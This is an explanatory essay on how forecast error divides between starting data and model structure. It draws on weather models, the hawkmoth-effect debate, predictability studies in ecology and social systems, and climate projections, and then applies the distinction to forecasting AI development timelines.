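Orrell had built large model errors into this system to match ECMWF's record. The experiment shows that fast error growth in the 500-hectopascal height is compatible with a poor model, but not that ECMWF's model was poor. The swap experiment is stronger evidence about recent forecasts because it changes the data and the model separately. It suggests that a weather service forecasting large pressure patterns about a week ahead would gain more from better starting data than from another model of similar quality. This may not apply to temperature near the ground, cloud cover and surface wind, for which Magnusson and colleagues believe the model matters much more. How much of the total error comes from each source remains unsettled.

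### Why a good fit does not identify the cause

Suppose a forecaster starts with a population of 100 and expects 10% growth a year, which gives 161 after five years. The actual figure is 177. A starting value of 110 would have given the right answer, and so would a growth rate of 12.1%. The forecaster can't tell from the final figure which was wrong, but could tell from an accurate count after one year, which would be 121 if the starting value was wrong and 112 if the growth rate was wrong.

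Weather forecasters have many such intermediate checks, but they also have far more numbers to adjust. Some researchers have tried to separate the two sources of error by the shape of the error curve, attributing exponential growth to the starting data and the rest to the model. According to *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015), the result can be ambiguous and misleading.

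The growth equation that Zhang and colleagues used shows why. They interpreted its constant term, b, as error spreading up from clouds and other small features, but noted that earlier studies usually interpreted it as model error. In a twin experiment b can't be model error, but in a real forecast it could be either or both.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested directly whether a good fit can identify the cause of forecast error. They first adjusted GraphCast's starting states for ten-day forecasts, as in their earlier work. They then left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself using low-rank adaptation, which adds a small correction to the numbers a neural network has learned. They fitted a separate correction for each of 36 start dates in 2017.

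Adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's forecast error by 79% over ten days, and adjusting only the model reduced it by 76%. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%, little more than either adjustment alone, which suggests that the two adjustments corrected much of the same error.

Vonich and Hakim also varied the balance between the two adjustments, from adjusting almost only the model to adjusting almost only the starting state. The 500-hectopascal height error fell by between 74% and about 80% throughout that range, so one could not infer the balance from the adjusted forecast's fit alone.

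The model adjustment achieved this with about 180,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 10.8 million for the starting state. But each version was fitted to the weather after one start date, so the adjustment was not a general repair of GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim also tried a separate model correction for each day of the forecast, which reduced the error by 87%. They could not tell how much of these gains came from real corrections and how much from overfitting, which is tuning a model to one particular outcome. They are now less sure that their earlier 30-day result points to a longer intrinsic limit.

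### Letting a second model decide

Vonich and Hakim's earlier adjustments had helped GraphCast much more than Pangu-Weather. To screen out changes that only compensated for GraphCast's faults, they now used a procedure that proposed two changes at each step, one to the starting state and one to GraphCast. It kept the change to the starting state only if that change improved both models' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, the procedure changed GraphCast instead.

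The table shows how much the 500-hectopascal height error fell, on average, when each uncorrected model used the adjusted starting states.

| Model that used the adjusted starting states | Without a veto | With Pangu-Weather's veto |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |
| Gap, in percentage points (from unrounded figures) | 64 | 10 |

When GraphCast used both its adjusted starting states and its model corrections, the procedure with the veto still reduced the error by 75%. The model correction could therefore account for much of what had looked like error in the starting data, with little loss of fit.

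Most of the narrowing came from a 48-point drop in GraphCast's improvement, and only 7 points came from Pangu-Weather doing better. The procedure itself also produced some of the closer agreement, because it selected changes that helped Pangu-Weather on these same dates. A third model that played no part in the selection would provide a more independent test. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that the veto could also miss faults that both models share and biases in ERA5, which they used as the truth.

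The model correction also can't be used to measure GraphCast's own error. Without the matching change to the starting state, it improved the forecast by 7% on the first day but made it 9% worse on the fifth. The two corrections worked only as a pair, so the veto limits the possible explanations but doesn't show how much of the error came from the data and how much from the model.

### Persistent and scattered errors

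A simpler way to tell the two sources of error apart is to start one centre's model from another centre's data. Vonich and Hakim review such experiments and report that persistent biases generally come from the model, while errors that vary from case to case generally come from the starting data. A model with the wrong rule for rain makes the same kind of mistake in every forecast. Errors in the starting data change with the weather and the available observations, so they tend to cancel out over many forecasts.

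To apply the diagnostic, a forecaster needs a series of past forecasts. The average squared error divides exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If four forecasts are too high by 3, 5, 4 and 4 units, the average error is 4 and almost all of the squared error is persistent. If the errors are 4, −4, 5 and −5, the average is zero and all of the squared error is scattered.

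Magnusson and colleagues found that, over the northern hemisphere, the laboratory's model drifted towards heights that were too low, whichever centre's data it started from. ECMWF's model drifted slightly the other way. As expected, the model therefore determined the average error, although the starting data had more effect on the typical size of errors.

Persistent error can also come from the data. All four sets of forecasts in the swap experiment looked too low from the start because the British estimate used to check them had a bias that its producers didn't correct until spring 2016. Where observations are sparse, a model's persistent faults can also enter the starting data through the short forecast used to prepare that data.

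Scattered error is harder to interpret. A model that makes both high- and low-pressure systems too weak produces errors in opposite directions, which can cancel out in the average. Magnusson and colleagues found that the model had more influence on day-to-day changes in error over North America than over Europe. They suspect this comes from differences in how the models represent the drag of the Rocky Mountains on the wind, which would matter most when certain weather systems cross the range.

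The drift that Orrell and colleagues measured was also mostly scattered. Its direction changed so unpredictably from one day to the next that correcting a forecast for the previous day's drift reduced the error by only 0.33%. If they were right to attribute this drift to the model, a model can cause large errors with almost no persistent bias. A persistent bias is still good evidence against a model once forecasters have checked the data, but its absence doesn't show that the model is sound.

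## Why might a wrong model be harder to allow for than wrong data?

Forecasters use ensembles of model runs to turn uncertainty about the starting data into probabilities. If 30% of the runs end in rain, they put the chance of rain at 30%. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this works only if the model is right. If the model is slightly wrong, the runs can agree closely and all miss what happens.

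### The demon's apprentices

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now called Laplace's demon, that knows the laws of nature and the exact present state of everything, and so can calculate the future. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true rules of a system but can measure its starting state only approximately, so its forecasts have initial-condition error. The Freshman Apprentice has the same imperfect measurements and a slightly wrong model, which adds structural model error.

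Both apprentices forecast the density of fish in a pond, r, as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman uses the logistic map, a standard equation for a population that grows until crowding cuts it back:

next week's r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule has an extra term:

next week's r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

Frigg and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If u stands for the Freshman's forecast, 4r(1 − r), the true rule then simplifies to

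next week's r = u − 0.02u(1 − u).

The true value is therefore never more than 2% below the Freshman's forecast for the coming week, and the gap is never more than 0.005.

Suppose the density is 0.3 and both apprentices know it to within 0.0001. The table shows the forecasts each gets from starting values between 0.2999 and 0.3001.

| Week | Freshman's forecasts | Senior's forecasts | Actual density |
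|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8398–0.8402 | 0.8371–0.8375 | 0.8373 |
| 2 | 0.5372–0.5380 | 0.5395–0.5404 | 0.5399 |
| 4 | 0.0220–0.0230 | 0.0248–0.0259 | 0.0253 |
| 6 | 0.3143–0.3274 | 0.3392–0.3524 | 0.3458 |
| 8 | 0.4199–0.4755 | 0.3189–0.3722 | 0.3453 |

Up to week 4 the Freshman's forecasts are wrong by less than 0.004, which would hardly matter for most purposes. By week 8 they all lie between 0.42 and 0.48, while the actual density is 0.35. The Senior's forecasts have spread out about as much, but their range still includes the actual density.

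The logistic map is chaotic, so it would have magnified a starting error of the same size as the Freshman's error just as quickly. The Freshman's ensemble fails because it represents only the starting error, which is much smaller than the error in the model. If the apprentices knew the density only to within 0.001, the Freshman's forecasts for week 8 would run from 0.19 to 0.72, a range that includes the outcome but is too wide to be much use. Perfect measurement wouldn't help either, since the Freshman's model gives 0.448 when started from exactly 0.3.

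Frigg and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,024 starting values and sorted the results into 32 equal bands of density. The two apprentices' distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but not at all after eight. The researchers then repeated the experiment from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. At eight weeks the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases. Almost half were about as misleading as in the first experiment, and the Freshman can't tell which forecasts are bad.

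### A casino with slightly wrong odds

The four-week forecasts look safe, so the Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on them. The odds are the reciprocals of the model's probabilities, so a £1 bet on an event with a model probability of one in ten pays £10 if the event happens.

Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and knew nothing about the pond that the Freshman didn't. In every round, each gambler bet a tenth of their money on the outcomes within one range of probability, such as between one in sixteen and one in eight. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money, and the other two were broke. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, giving the casino £1 million each time, most of the casinos went bust within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40.

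The casino loses because it offers long odds on events that the model wrongly treats as rare. If the model gives an event a probability of one in 200 but it happens one time in 20, a gambler who stakes £1 on it 20 times at those odds can expect to pay £20 and collect £200. A forecast can look nearly right overall and still be ruinous for someone who relies on its small probabilities, as an insurer does.

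### From the pond to other models

Erica Thompson, a climate researcher, introduced the name "hawkmoth effect" in 2013 for this sensitivity to a model's structure. The name alludes to the "butterfly effect", which in this debate means any sensitive dependence on the starting state. Hawkmoths belong to the same order of insects as butterflies but are better camouflaged. Thompson and Smith write in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect* that a model's equations can be arbitrarily close to the correct ones without its solutions being close to the correct solutions.

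Frigg and colleagues consider the hawkmoth effect the more serious of the two. Probabilities can deal with the butterfly effect, but they know of no comparable remedy for the hawkmoth effect. They also claim that the problem is general, and that even the slightest structural error compromises the probabilities that a nonlinear model produces. (In a nonlinear model, effects are not simply proportional to causes.)

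This general claim relies on the mathematics of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if sufficiently small changes to its equations don't change its overall behavior, meaning that one could stretch a diagram of all its possible paths, without tearing it, into a diagram of the changed system's paths. In 1962 the mathematician Maurício Peixoto showed that stability is typical of a broad class of systems that move on a two-dimensional surface, in that any such system that isn't stable has stable ones arbitrarily close to it. But in 1966 Stephen Smale showed that in higher dimensions some systems have no stable system nearby.

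Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first have to show that it is structurally stable. They call their reasoning a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof that the probabilities from similar models must diverge.

### What the theorems do not prove

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that the theorems don't support the claim. Structural stability is a guarantee that covers every similar model, so a single exception breaks it, even if almost all the others give nearly identical forecasts. Their example is the solar system, which astronomers predict extremely well although it is structurally unstable.

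A forecaster also can't work out from a model's lack of structural stability how large an error will become or how soon. Chaotic systems have a rate of error growth, which a forecaster can use to calculate how long a forecast will last. Structural stability concerns only the overall pattern of paths, which a tiny change to an unstable model can alter.

Smale's theorem also doesn't show that unstable systems are common. It concerns which systems lie close to which others, and closeness is a poor guide to how common they are. For example, every number on a line has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being a fraction.

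The theorems that Frigg and colleagues cite don't apply to the pond. They cover rules that can be run backwards, so that each state has only one possible predecessor. The logistic map can't be run backwards, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

Nabergall and colleagues also considered a true structural counterpart of chaos, which the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson had proposed in *Structural Chaos* (2015) and called "structural mixing". In their version, a system has this property if, for any region of the possible states, some model arbitrarily close to the true one carries the same starting state into that region. This condition is much stronger than a lack of structural stability, but even it would not show how fast the errors grow, which forecasters need to know.

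Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, accepts part of this criticism, agreeing that Smale's theorem allows for whole classes of stable climate models and gives little indication of how soon instability would affect a forecast. But Lam rejects the conclusion that structural stability is irrelevant to prediction. A model without it may settle into a different long-run pattern from the real climate, which could make its forecasts unreliable even if nobody can calculate a rate of error growth.

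The objections to the general claim succeed. The theorems show that similar equations can behave differently, but not that forecasts from slightly wrong models usually fail.

### Whether the pond is a fair example

Nabergall and colleagues also object to Frigg and colleagues' test for whether two models are close, which uses the largest difference between their forecasts one step ahead. Their first theorem shows that this test is easy to pass. Any function whose values stay within fixed limits can be multiplied by a small enough number and added to the logistic map, scaled slightly if necessary, to give a new model that counts as close to the old one. Since the added function can be almost anything, there are "close" models with almost any behaviour, and finding one that diverges quickly is weak evidence about the errors scientists really make.

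Their second theorem concerns polynomials, which are sums of powers of r. A polynomial can have large coefficients and still be almost zero everywhere between 0 and 1, because its terms cancel out. Nabergall and colleagues say that the extra term in the pond's true rule is such a polynomial. It is small between 0 and 1 but very large outside that range.

The first theorem is a good reason not to generalise from the pond, but the second is a weaker objection. The density of fish can't go below 0 or above 1, so the size of the extra term outside that range doesn't affect the forecasts. Nabergall and colleagues also point out that two rules can be close in value and have very different slopes, but in this example the slopes never differ by more than 2%. The Freshman's model is close to the truth by any ordinary standard. A small structural error does ruin the pond forecast, but the example can't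 show how often this happens in models of real systems.

Nabergall and colleagues agree that small changes to a model sometimes make a large difference to its results, but they report that climate scientists and meteorologists usually find that such changes, including retuning, make little difference. One of their exceptions is the hole in the ozone layer. Models predicted it only once they included chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds, and no change to the starting data would have produced it. Another is Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, ECMWF's ensemble predicted that the storm would hit New York, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. Sandy is weaker evidence because the two centres also start their forecasts from different data.

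### Structural error without chaos

In *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, Dethier (2021) argues that the dispute over a structural version of chaos is irrelevant, because small errors in a model's dynamics can lead to wrong results with or without anything like chaos.

A forecaster might expect a quantity that starts at 1 to double every year, when its growth actually follows an S-shaped curve and slows as it approaches a ceiling of 100. After one year the forecast is 2 and the true figure is 1.98. After three years they are 8 and 7.5, and after ten years they are 1,024 and 91. Nothing here is chaotic, and a 5% error in the starting value remains a 5% error in the forecast. An ensemble that varied only the starting value, by 5% either side of 1, would give a range of 973 to 1,075 for year ten, which is more than ten times the true figure.

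A slightly wrong model of a chaotic system can still answer some questions. When Frigg and colleagues ran the pond for 16 and then 32 weeks, the apprentices' distributions began to resemble each other again. By then the starting density no longer mattered, and both distributions were approaching the pond's long-run average pattern. The Freshman could estimate reasonably well how often the pond is nearly empty, but not whether it will be nearly empty in week 8. Frigg and colleagues warn against expecting this in general, because similar models need not have similar long-run patterns, and a changing system such as the climate may have no fixed pattern.

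### The reply and what survives

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle its ability to produce probabilities good enough to act on. This is narrower than the 2014 claim that the slightest structural error compromises any nonlinear model. Forecasters still have to find out whether their own model is unstable and whether the instability matters for their forecast.

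The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Lam points out that both accept that structural error is a real worry in some cases. They disagree mainly about how many cases, and about what structural stability has to do with it. Lam suggests that a model need not be structurally stable in the strict mathematical sense, only stable enough for its purpose. The Freshman's model is stable enough for a rough two-week forecast but not for an eight-week one.

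There is no general theorem for determining whether a small structural error will ruin a forecast, so forecasters have to check case by case. They can change the model's structure in plausible ways to see whether the forecast changes, and compare past forecasts with what happened. A forecaster who has done neither has no basis for assuming that a nearly right model gives nearly right probabilities.

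### Why varying the parameters is not enough

A common way to express doubt about a model is to run it with many parameter values. This accounts for errors in the parameters, but Frigg and colleagues point out that if the model's structure is wrong, no parameter values will make the model right.

The Freshman could try this by replacing the 4 in the logistic map with a slightly different growth number. The true rule behaves as though this number were 4 when the pond is half full and almost 3.92 when it is nearly empty or nearly full, so no single value can match it at every density. The table compares three values, using an exactly known starting density for each.

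| Growth number | Largest error one week ahead | Week 8, starting from 0.3 | Week 8, starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0050 | 0.448 | 0.358 |
| 3.99865 | 0.0048 | 0.345 | 0.507 |
| 3.986 | 0.0035 | 0.059 | 0.920 |
| True rule | 0 | 0.345 | 0.216 |

A growth number of 3.986 matches the true rule about as closely as any other one week ahead, but its eight-week forecasts are the worst in the table. A growth number of 3.99865 gives exactly the right answer starting from 0.3, so a forecaster with only that record would probably adopt it, but it does worse than the original 4 when starting from 0.4.

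An ensemble that used every growth number between 3.986 and 4 would include the right answer when started from 0.3. When started from 0.4, its forecasts would run from 0.36 to nearly 1 and miss the actual density of 0.22. A wider range of growth numbers would eventually include it, but the Freshman could not work out how wide to make the range from uncertainty about the growth number.

Running models with different structures is a better test, because it shows whether the choice of structure affects the forecast. But it doesn't produce reliable probabilities either. Frigg and colleagues consider running every possible model and weighting each by how plausible it is. They object that nobody can define the set of all possible models, that any way of spreading probability across it may be arbitrary, and that the models people try may not include a correct one. Thompson and Smith add that how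 much the models' forecasts differ may reveal little about whether any of the models is good enough. Models that all leave out the same process can produce similar forecasts that are all wrong.

Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest allowing for structural error by refusing to offer very long odds. In their casino, the Freshman set a minimum probability and treated every event as at least that likely. With a minimum of 5%, two of the nine gamblers still took money from the casino. With 10% only one did, and with 20% none did. The resulting figures are no longer true probabilities, because the figures for an event and its opposite can add up to more than one. The Freshman also couldn't work out the right minimum from the model and found it only by watching how the bets turned out, so a forecaster who wants to make this kind of allowance needs a record of past forecasts and their outcomes.

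## How can the distinction be applied to AI development, which has no known equations?

Meteorologists can run twin experiments because they know the equations of air flow. Nobody has comparable equations for AI development, which depends on chips, money, research ideas and the decisions of companies and governments. An AI forecast still has a state, a model, outside influences and a target, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a weather forecast.

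### The parts of an AI forecast

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published a forecast simple enough to describe in full. It predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers.

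In 2026 one of the group's forecasters estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expected an Automated Coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings, or about 21 months.

| Part | Weather forecast | Coding uplift forecast | Other choices for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere | Uplift of 2 | Benchmark scores, time horizon, effective compute |
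| Structure of the model | Equations of air flow | The excess over 1 grows exponentially | Other trend lines, compute-based models, expert judgment |
| Parameters | Numbers in the rules for clouds and rain | Doubling time of five months | Growth rates of spending or software efficiency |
| Outside influences | Sunlight | Nothing slows progress except technical limits | Investment, chip supply, policy |
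| Target | Tomorrow's temperature in one city | Date when uplift reaches 20 | A benchmark score, the automation of all jobs |

An AI system's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for software improvements.

None of these numbers is a complete description of an AI industry's state, because two industries with the same coding uplift could develop very differently if one had twice as many chips or an unreleased training method. The model omits the chips and the training method, which is a structural model error that better measurement of uplift would not fix. Forecasters also measure uplift only roughly, which adds initial-condition error.

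A trend line extends one measure of capability into the future. A compute-based model works from trends in chips, investment and the computing power used in training. Experts also use models, but these are in their heads, so nobody can rerun them with one assumption changed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. If they are using the same data, their models or parameters must differ.

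The choice of target can matter more than any of this. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a target could also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. One has to check that two AI forecasts are about the same event before treating a gap between them as an error in either.

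### Policy as part of the system or as given

A forecaster also has to decide what to predict and what to take as given. Suppose an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028 without government intervention, but a government might impose a slowdown that adds four years, and its decision is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The actual date is then equally likely to be 2028 or 2032. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 2030, which is certain to be off by two years, and no data or model could improve on it. Someone forecasting the date assuming no government intervenes could be exactly right.

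The world is the same in both cases, but taking the government's decision as given turns part of the intrinsic limit into scenario uncertainty. How predictable AI development is, even in principle, therefore depends on what the forecast takes as given.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. The group acknowledged that it had not been clear about this before. Its earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. Two forecasters who agreed about the technology could therefore have given different dates.

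Conditional forecasts are also useful to policymakers. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend forecasting how AI progress would vary with investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

A conditional forecast is hard to check if its condition fails. If governments slow AI development and the Automated Coder arrives late, the delay neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is also hard to verify, because a company might delay a system for technical, commercial and political reasons at once. A forecaster can reduce the problem by publishing dates under several conditions that outsiders can observe, such as a stated level of spending on chips. But a forecast may affect whether its condition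 holds, since a prediction of rapid progress can change policy or investment.

### Whether an intrinsic limit means anything without equations

One could object that intrinsic predictability is meaningless for AI development, because no one has a model of it trustworthy enough for a twin experiment.

Running an untrusted model twice from slightly different starting points doesn't show whether AI development has an intrinsic limit on predictability. If the coding uplift model starts from 2.1 instead of 2.0, the Automated Coder arrives about three weeks earlier. The difference would still be three weeks if the target were an uplift of 2,000 instead of 20, and halving the starting error would roughly halve the difference. The experiment finds no limit because an exponential trend can't produce one. Testing the atmosphere's predictability with Pangu-Weather, which lacks the butterfly effect,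 was similarly unhelpful.

Twin experiments require known equations, but they are only one way of measuring a limit on predictability, and the limit can exist without them. If a date depends on a coin toss, it's unpredictable whether or not anyone has a model. The harder problem is finding evidence of such a limit in a system whose rules are unknown. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews many attempts, some based on patterns in data and others on a system's mechanisms. The aim is to compare the best existing forecasts with the best possible ones, because a large gap would mean that better methods are worth pursuing.

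### Regularity in past data

One approach is to look for repeated patterns in a system's past. *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series* (Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues, 2019) does this with permutation entropy, which measures how evenly a series is spread across the possible orderings of neighbouring values.

Their example is a population that goes 6, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5, 3. Taking three neighbouring values at a time gives six groups, starting with 6, 9, 11 and then 9, 11, 6. Three different values can come in six orders, and four of them occur here:

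| Order | Groups | Share of groups, p |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle, high | 6, 9, 11 and 6, 8, 13 | 1/3 |
| Middle, high, low | 9, 11, 6 and 8, 13, 5 | 1/3 |
| High, low, middle | 11, 6, 8 | 1/6 |
| High, middle, low | 13, 5, 3 | 1/6 |

The entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the orders, which comes to 1.92. Dividing by log₂ 6, the highest possible value, gives a score of 0.74. The score ranges from 0, when one order always occurs and the past is a good guide to the next order, to 1, when all six are equally common.

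Pennekamp and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts how accurate forecasts are, using a version of it that gives more weight to large changes. They collected 461 time series of animal and other populations from the field and the laboratory, each with 30 to 197 observations. They fitted a flexible forecasting method to the first two-thirds of each series and measured its error on the last third.

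Series with higher entropy were harder to forecast, as expected, but entropy explained only 21% of the variation in forecast error. The length of the series explained 18%. A high entropy score can also result from careless counting, which makes a regular population look irregular. Permutation entropy therefore measures how predictable the record is, and the population itself may be more predictable.

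*Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting* (Feistel, Domagk and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with other measures of regularity. The researchers applied eight forecasting models to 2,807 weekly series from 66 sites on the German electricity grid, using 105 weeks of data to forecast the next 36. Two measures calculated from the first 105 weeks alone correlated strongly with the accuracy of all eight models. Before running any model, an operator could use them to identify series that are likely to produce poor forecasts. But the operator could learn from thousands of similar series which values of the measures signal a poor forecast.

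AI development has no such collection. Pennekamp and colleagues say that permutation entropy rarely works with fewer than 30 observations. A quarterly measure of AI capability would take seven and a half years to reach that number, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that AI systems score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them.

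The score would be misleading even with enough data. A steadily rising series contains only the order "low, middle, high", so its entropy is 0. AI forecasters often follow the best result achieved so far, which can never fall. Such a record would look perfectly regular whether capability was about to speed up or level off. Removing the trend avoids this, but it raised the score from 0 to 0.6 in an example by Pennekamp and colleagues. The score would then depend on which trend the forecaster removed, and the trend is one of the things in dispute.

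### Rerunning a simulated process

Another approach is to repeatedly simulate a process that includes chance, starting from identical conditions each time. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) did this in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, after trying to forecast how widely Twitter posts would spread.

They first used real data, 852 million posts from February 2015 that each linked to one of 100 popular websites. They predicted how many times other users would repost each post, using information available before it appeared. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

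Information about a post's content gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2, and adding the user's past success raised it to 0.42. The best result was 0.48, for a subset of posts with complete information. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the variables together, so Martin and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining variation was chance. They acknowledged that the data could not rule out a missing variable or a better model.

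They therefore built an artificial network of 7 million users in which posts spread like an infection, with each new reposter passing the post to each neighbour with a fixed probability. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for every pairing of one of 10,000 starting users with one of 800 levels of infectiousness, or 8 billion runs in all. Runs of the same pairing differed only by chance, so no forecaster could have explained the variation between them.

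When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched the average spread on Twitter, a forecaster who knew everything except the chance events would have reached an R² of 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the forecaster could reach at most 0.60, even knowing each post's infectiousness exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because more variation produces more highly infectious posts, which spread more widely and more erratically.

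Imperfect knowledge lowered the score further. In one set of runs, increasing the error in the estimate of infectiousness from 20% to 30% reduced R² from 0.8 to below 0.6. A forecaster who scored 0.48 on real Twitter data could therefore be close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

These ceilings apply to the simulation, which Martin and colleagues call a dramatic simplification, though they could adjust it to match the spread of hundreds of millions of real posts. One could build a similar simulation of AI development, with random research breakthroughs and supply problems, and rerun it many times. But with only one real history for comparison, one couldn't tell whether random breakthroughs should come every two years or every ten on average, and the simulation's ceiling would mostly reflect the rate one chose. One could still use the simulation to work out how much randomness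 there would have to be before better data stopped helping.

### Comparing cases that look alike

A poor result may also reflect one researcher's poor method, a weakness that large forecasting competitions address. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran one such competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families up to the child's ninth birthday.

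The 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. They could see the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

The teams used many different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The teams also tended to make poor predictions for the same families. Changing the method evidently made little difference, but all the teams had the same data, so their shared failure could have come from missing information or from chance. Agreement between methods of forecasting AI is likewise weak evidence of accuracy if the methods rely on the same data.

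Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the failure into two parts. They imagine grouping together all children whose recorded variables are identical. The best prediction for every child in a group, judged by squared error, is the group's average. Then

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error.

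Irreducible error is the variance of outcomes within groups. Learning error is the average squared gap between the algorithm's prediction and the group's true average.

Suppose four children with identical records get grades of 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4. The grades have an average of 3 and a variance of 0.625. If an algorithm predicts 2.8 for all of them, its learning error is 0.2², or 0.04, and its mean squared error is 0.665. Perfecting the algorithm would remove only the 0.04.

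To find out where irreducible error comes from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the most accurate algorithm predicted. Some surprises came from events after age nine. One girl's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and played video games, and he recovered once his mother stopped it. Other surprises came from facts the study had not recorded or had recorded too coarsely.

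"Irreducible" error is therefore not necessarily intrinsic. A new survey question about neighbours who help with childcare could reduce it, although no new algorithm could. The intrinsic limit includes only the error that would remain after every possible measurement. Lundberg and colleagues don't estimate how large that remaining error is, or quantify their own two-way split.

The split also shows that "more data" can mean two things with different effects. Data on more families would reduce learning error and leave irreducible error unchanged. Data on more variables for each family would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because each group of similar families would have fewer members from which to learn its average.

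The second problem is severe for AI. Forecasters can easily list more variables that might matter, such as chip supply, the number of researchers and the quality of training data, but they can't collect more histories of AI development. With only one history, they also can't measure how much outcomes vary between identical cases.

Forecasters could apply the distinction to smaller questions. For example, they could measure how much benchmark scores differ among AI systems trained at about the same time with similar amounts of computing power. These differences would provide an estimate of the irreducible error in predicting a system's score from its date and computing power. They would be much less useful for forecasting when an Automated Coder will arrive. AI companies buy similar chips and read the same research, so a shortage or a discovery could affect all their systems together, and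 comparing the systems with each other wouldn't reveal that shared effect.

Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions to be better over short periods, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. Both conditions may hold for an AI capability score a few months ahead, so the poor predictions of children's life outcomes don't imply that short-range AI forecasts must fail.

### Dividing uncertainty between models and scenarios

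Climate scientists also have only one history to observe, and their forecasts depend on policy. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, worked with 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. They divided the spread in the results into three parts:

total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

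Internal variability is the natural fluctuation of the climate that would continue even if nothing outside it changed. Hawkins and Sutton estimated it by fitting a smooth curve to each model run and measuring how far the run departed from the curve. Model uncertainty is the spread between different models' curves under the same scenario. Scenario uncertainty is the spread between scenarios after averaging over the models.

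The table uses invented numbers to show why the shares change with lead time. Internal variability has a constant standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The standard deviation between models grows by 0.07 °C per decade. The standard deviation between scenarios is 0.012 °C after one decade and grows with the square of time.

| Lead time | Internal variability | Model uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
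| 1 decade | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 3 decades | 15% | 67% | 18% |
| 9 decades | 1% | 29% | 70% |

Internal variability is just as large after nine decades as after one, but by then the other two sources of uncertainty have overtaken it. Hawkins and Sutton found a broadly similar sequence for regional temperatures. The main source of uncertainty is internal variability in the near term, differences between models a few decades ahead, and emissions towards the end of the century. They concluded that better science could reduce uncertainty about the next few decades.

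The shares also depend on what is being forecast. Hawkins concluded in the poster *Quantifying the sources of uncertainty in projections of regional climate change* that better climate models would reduce total uncertainty more for temperature than for precipitation.

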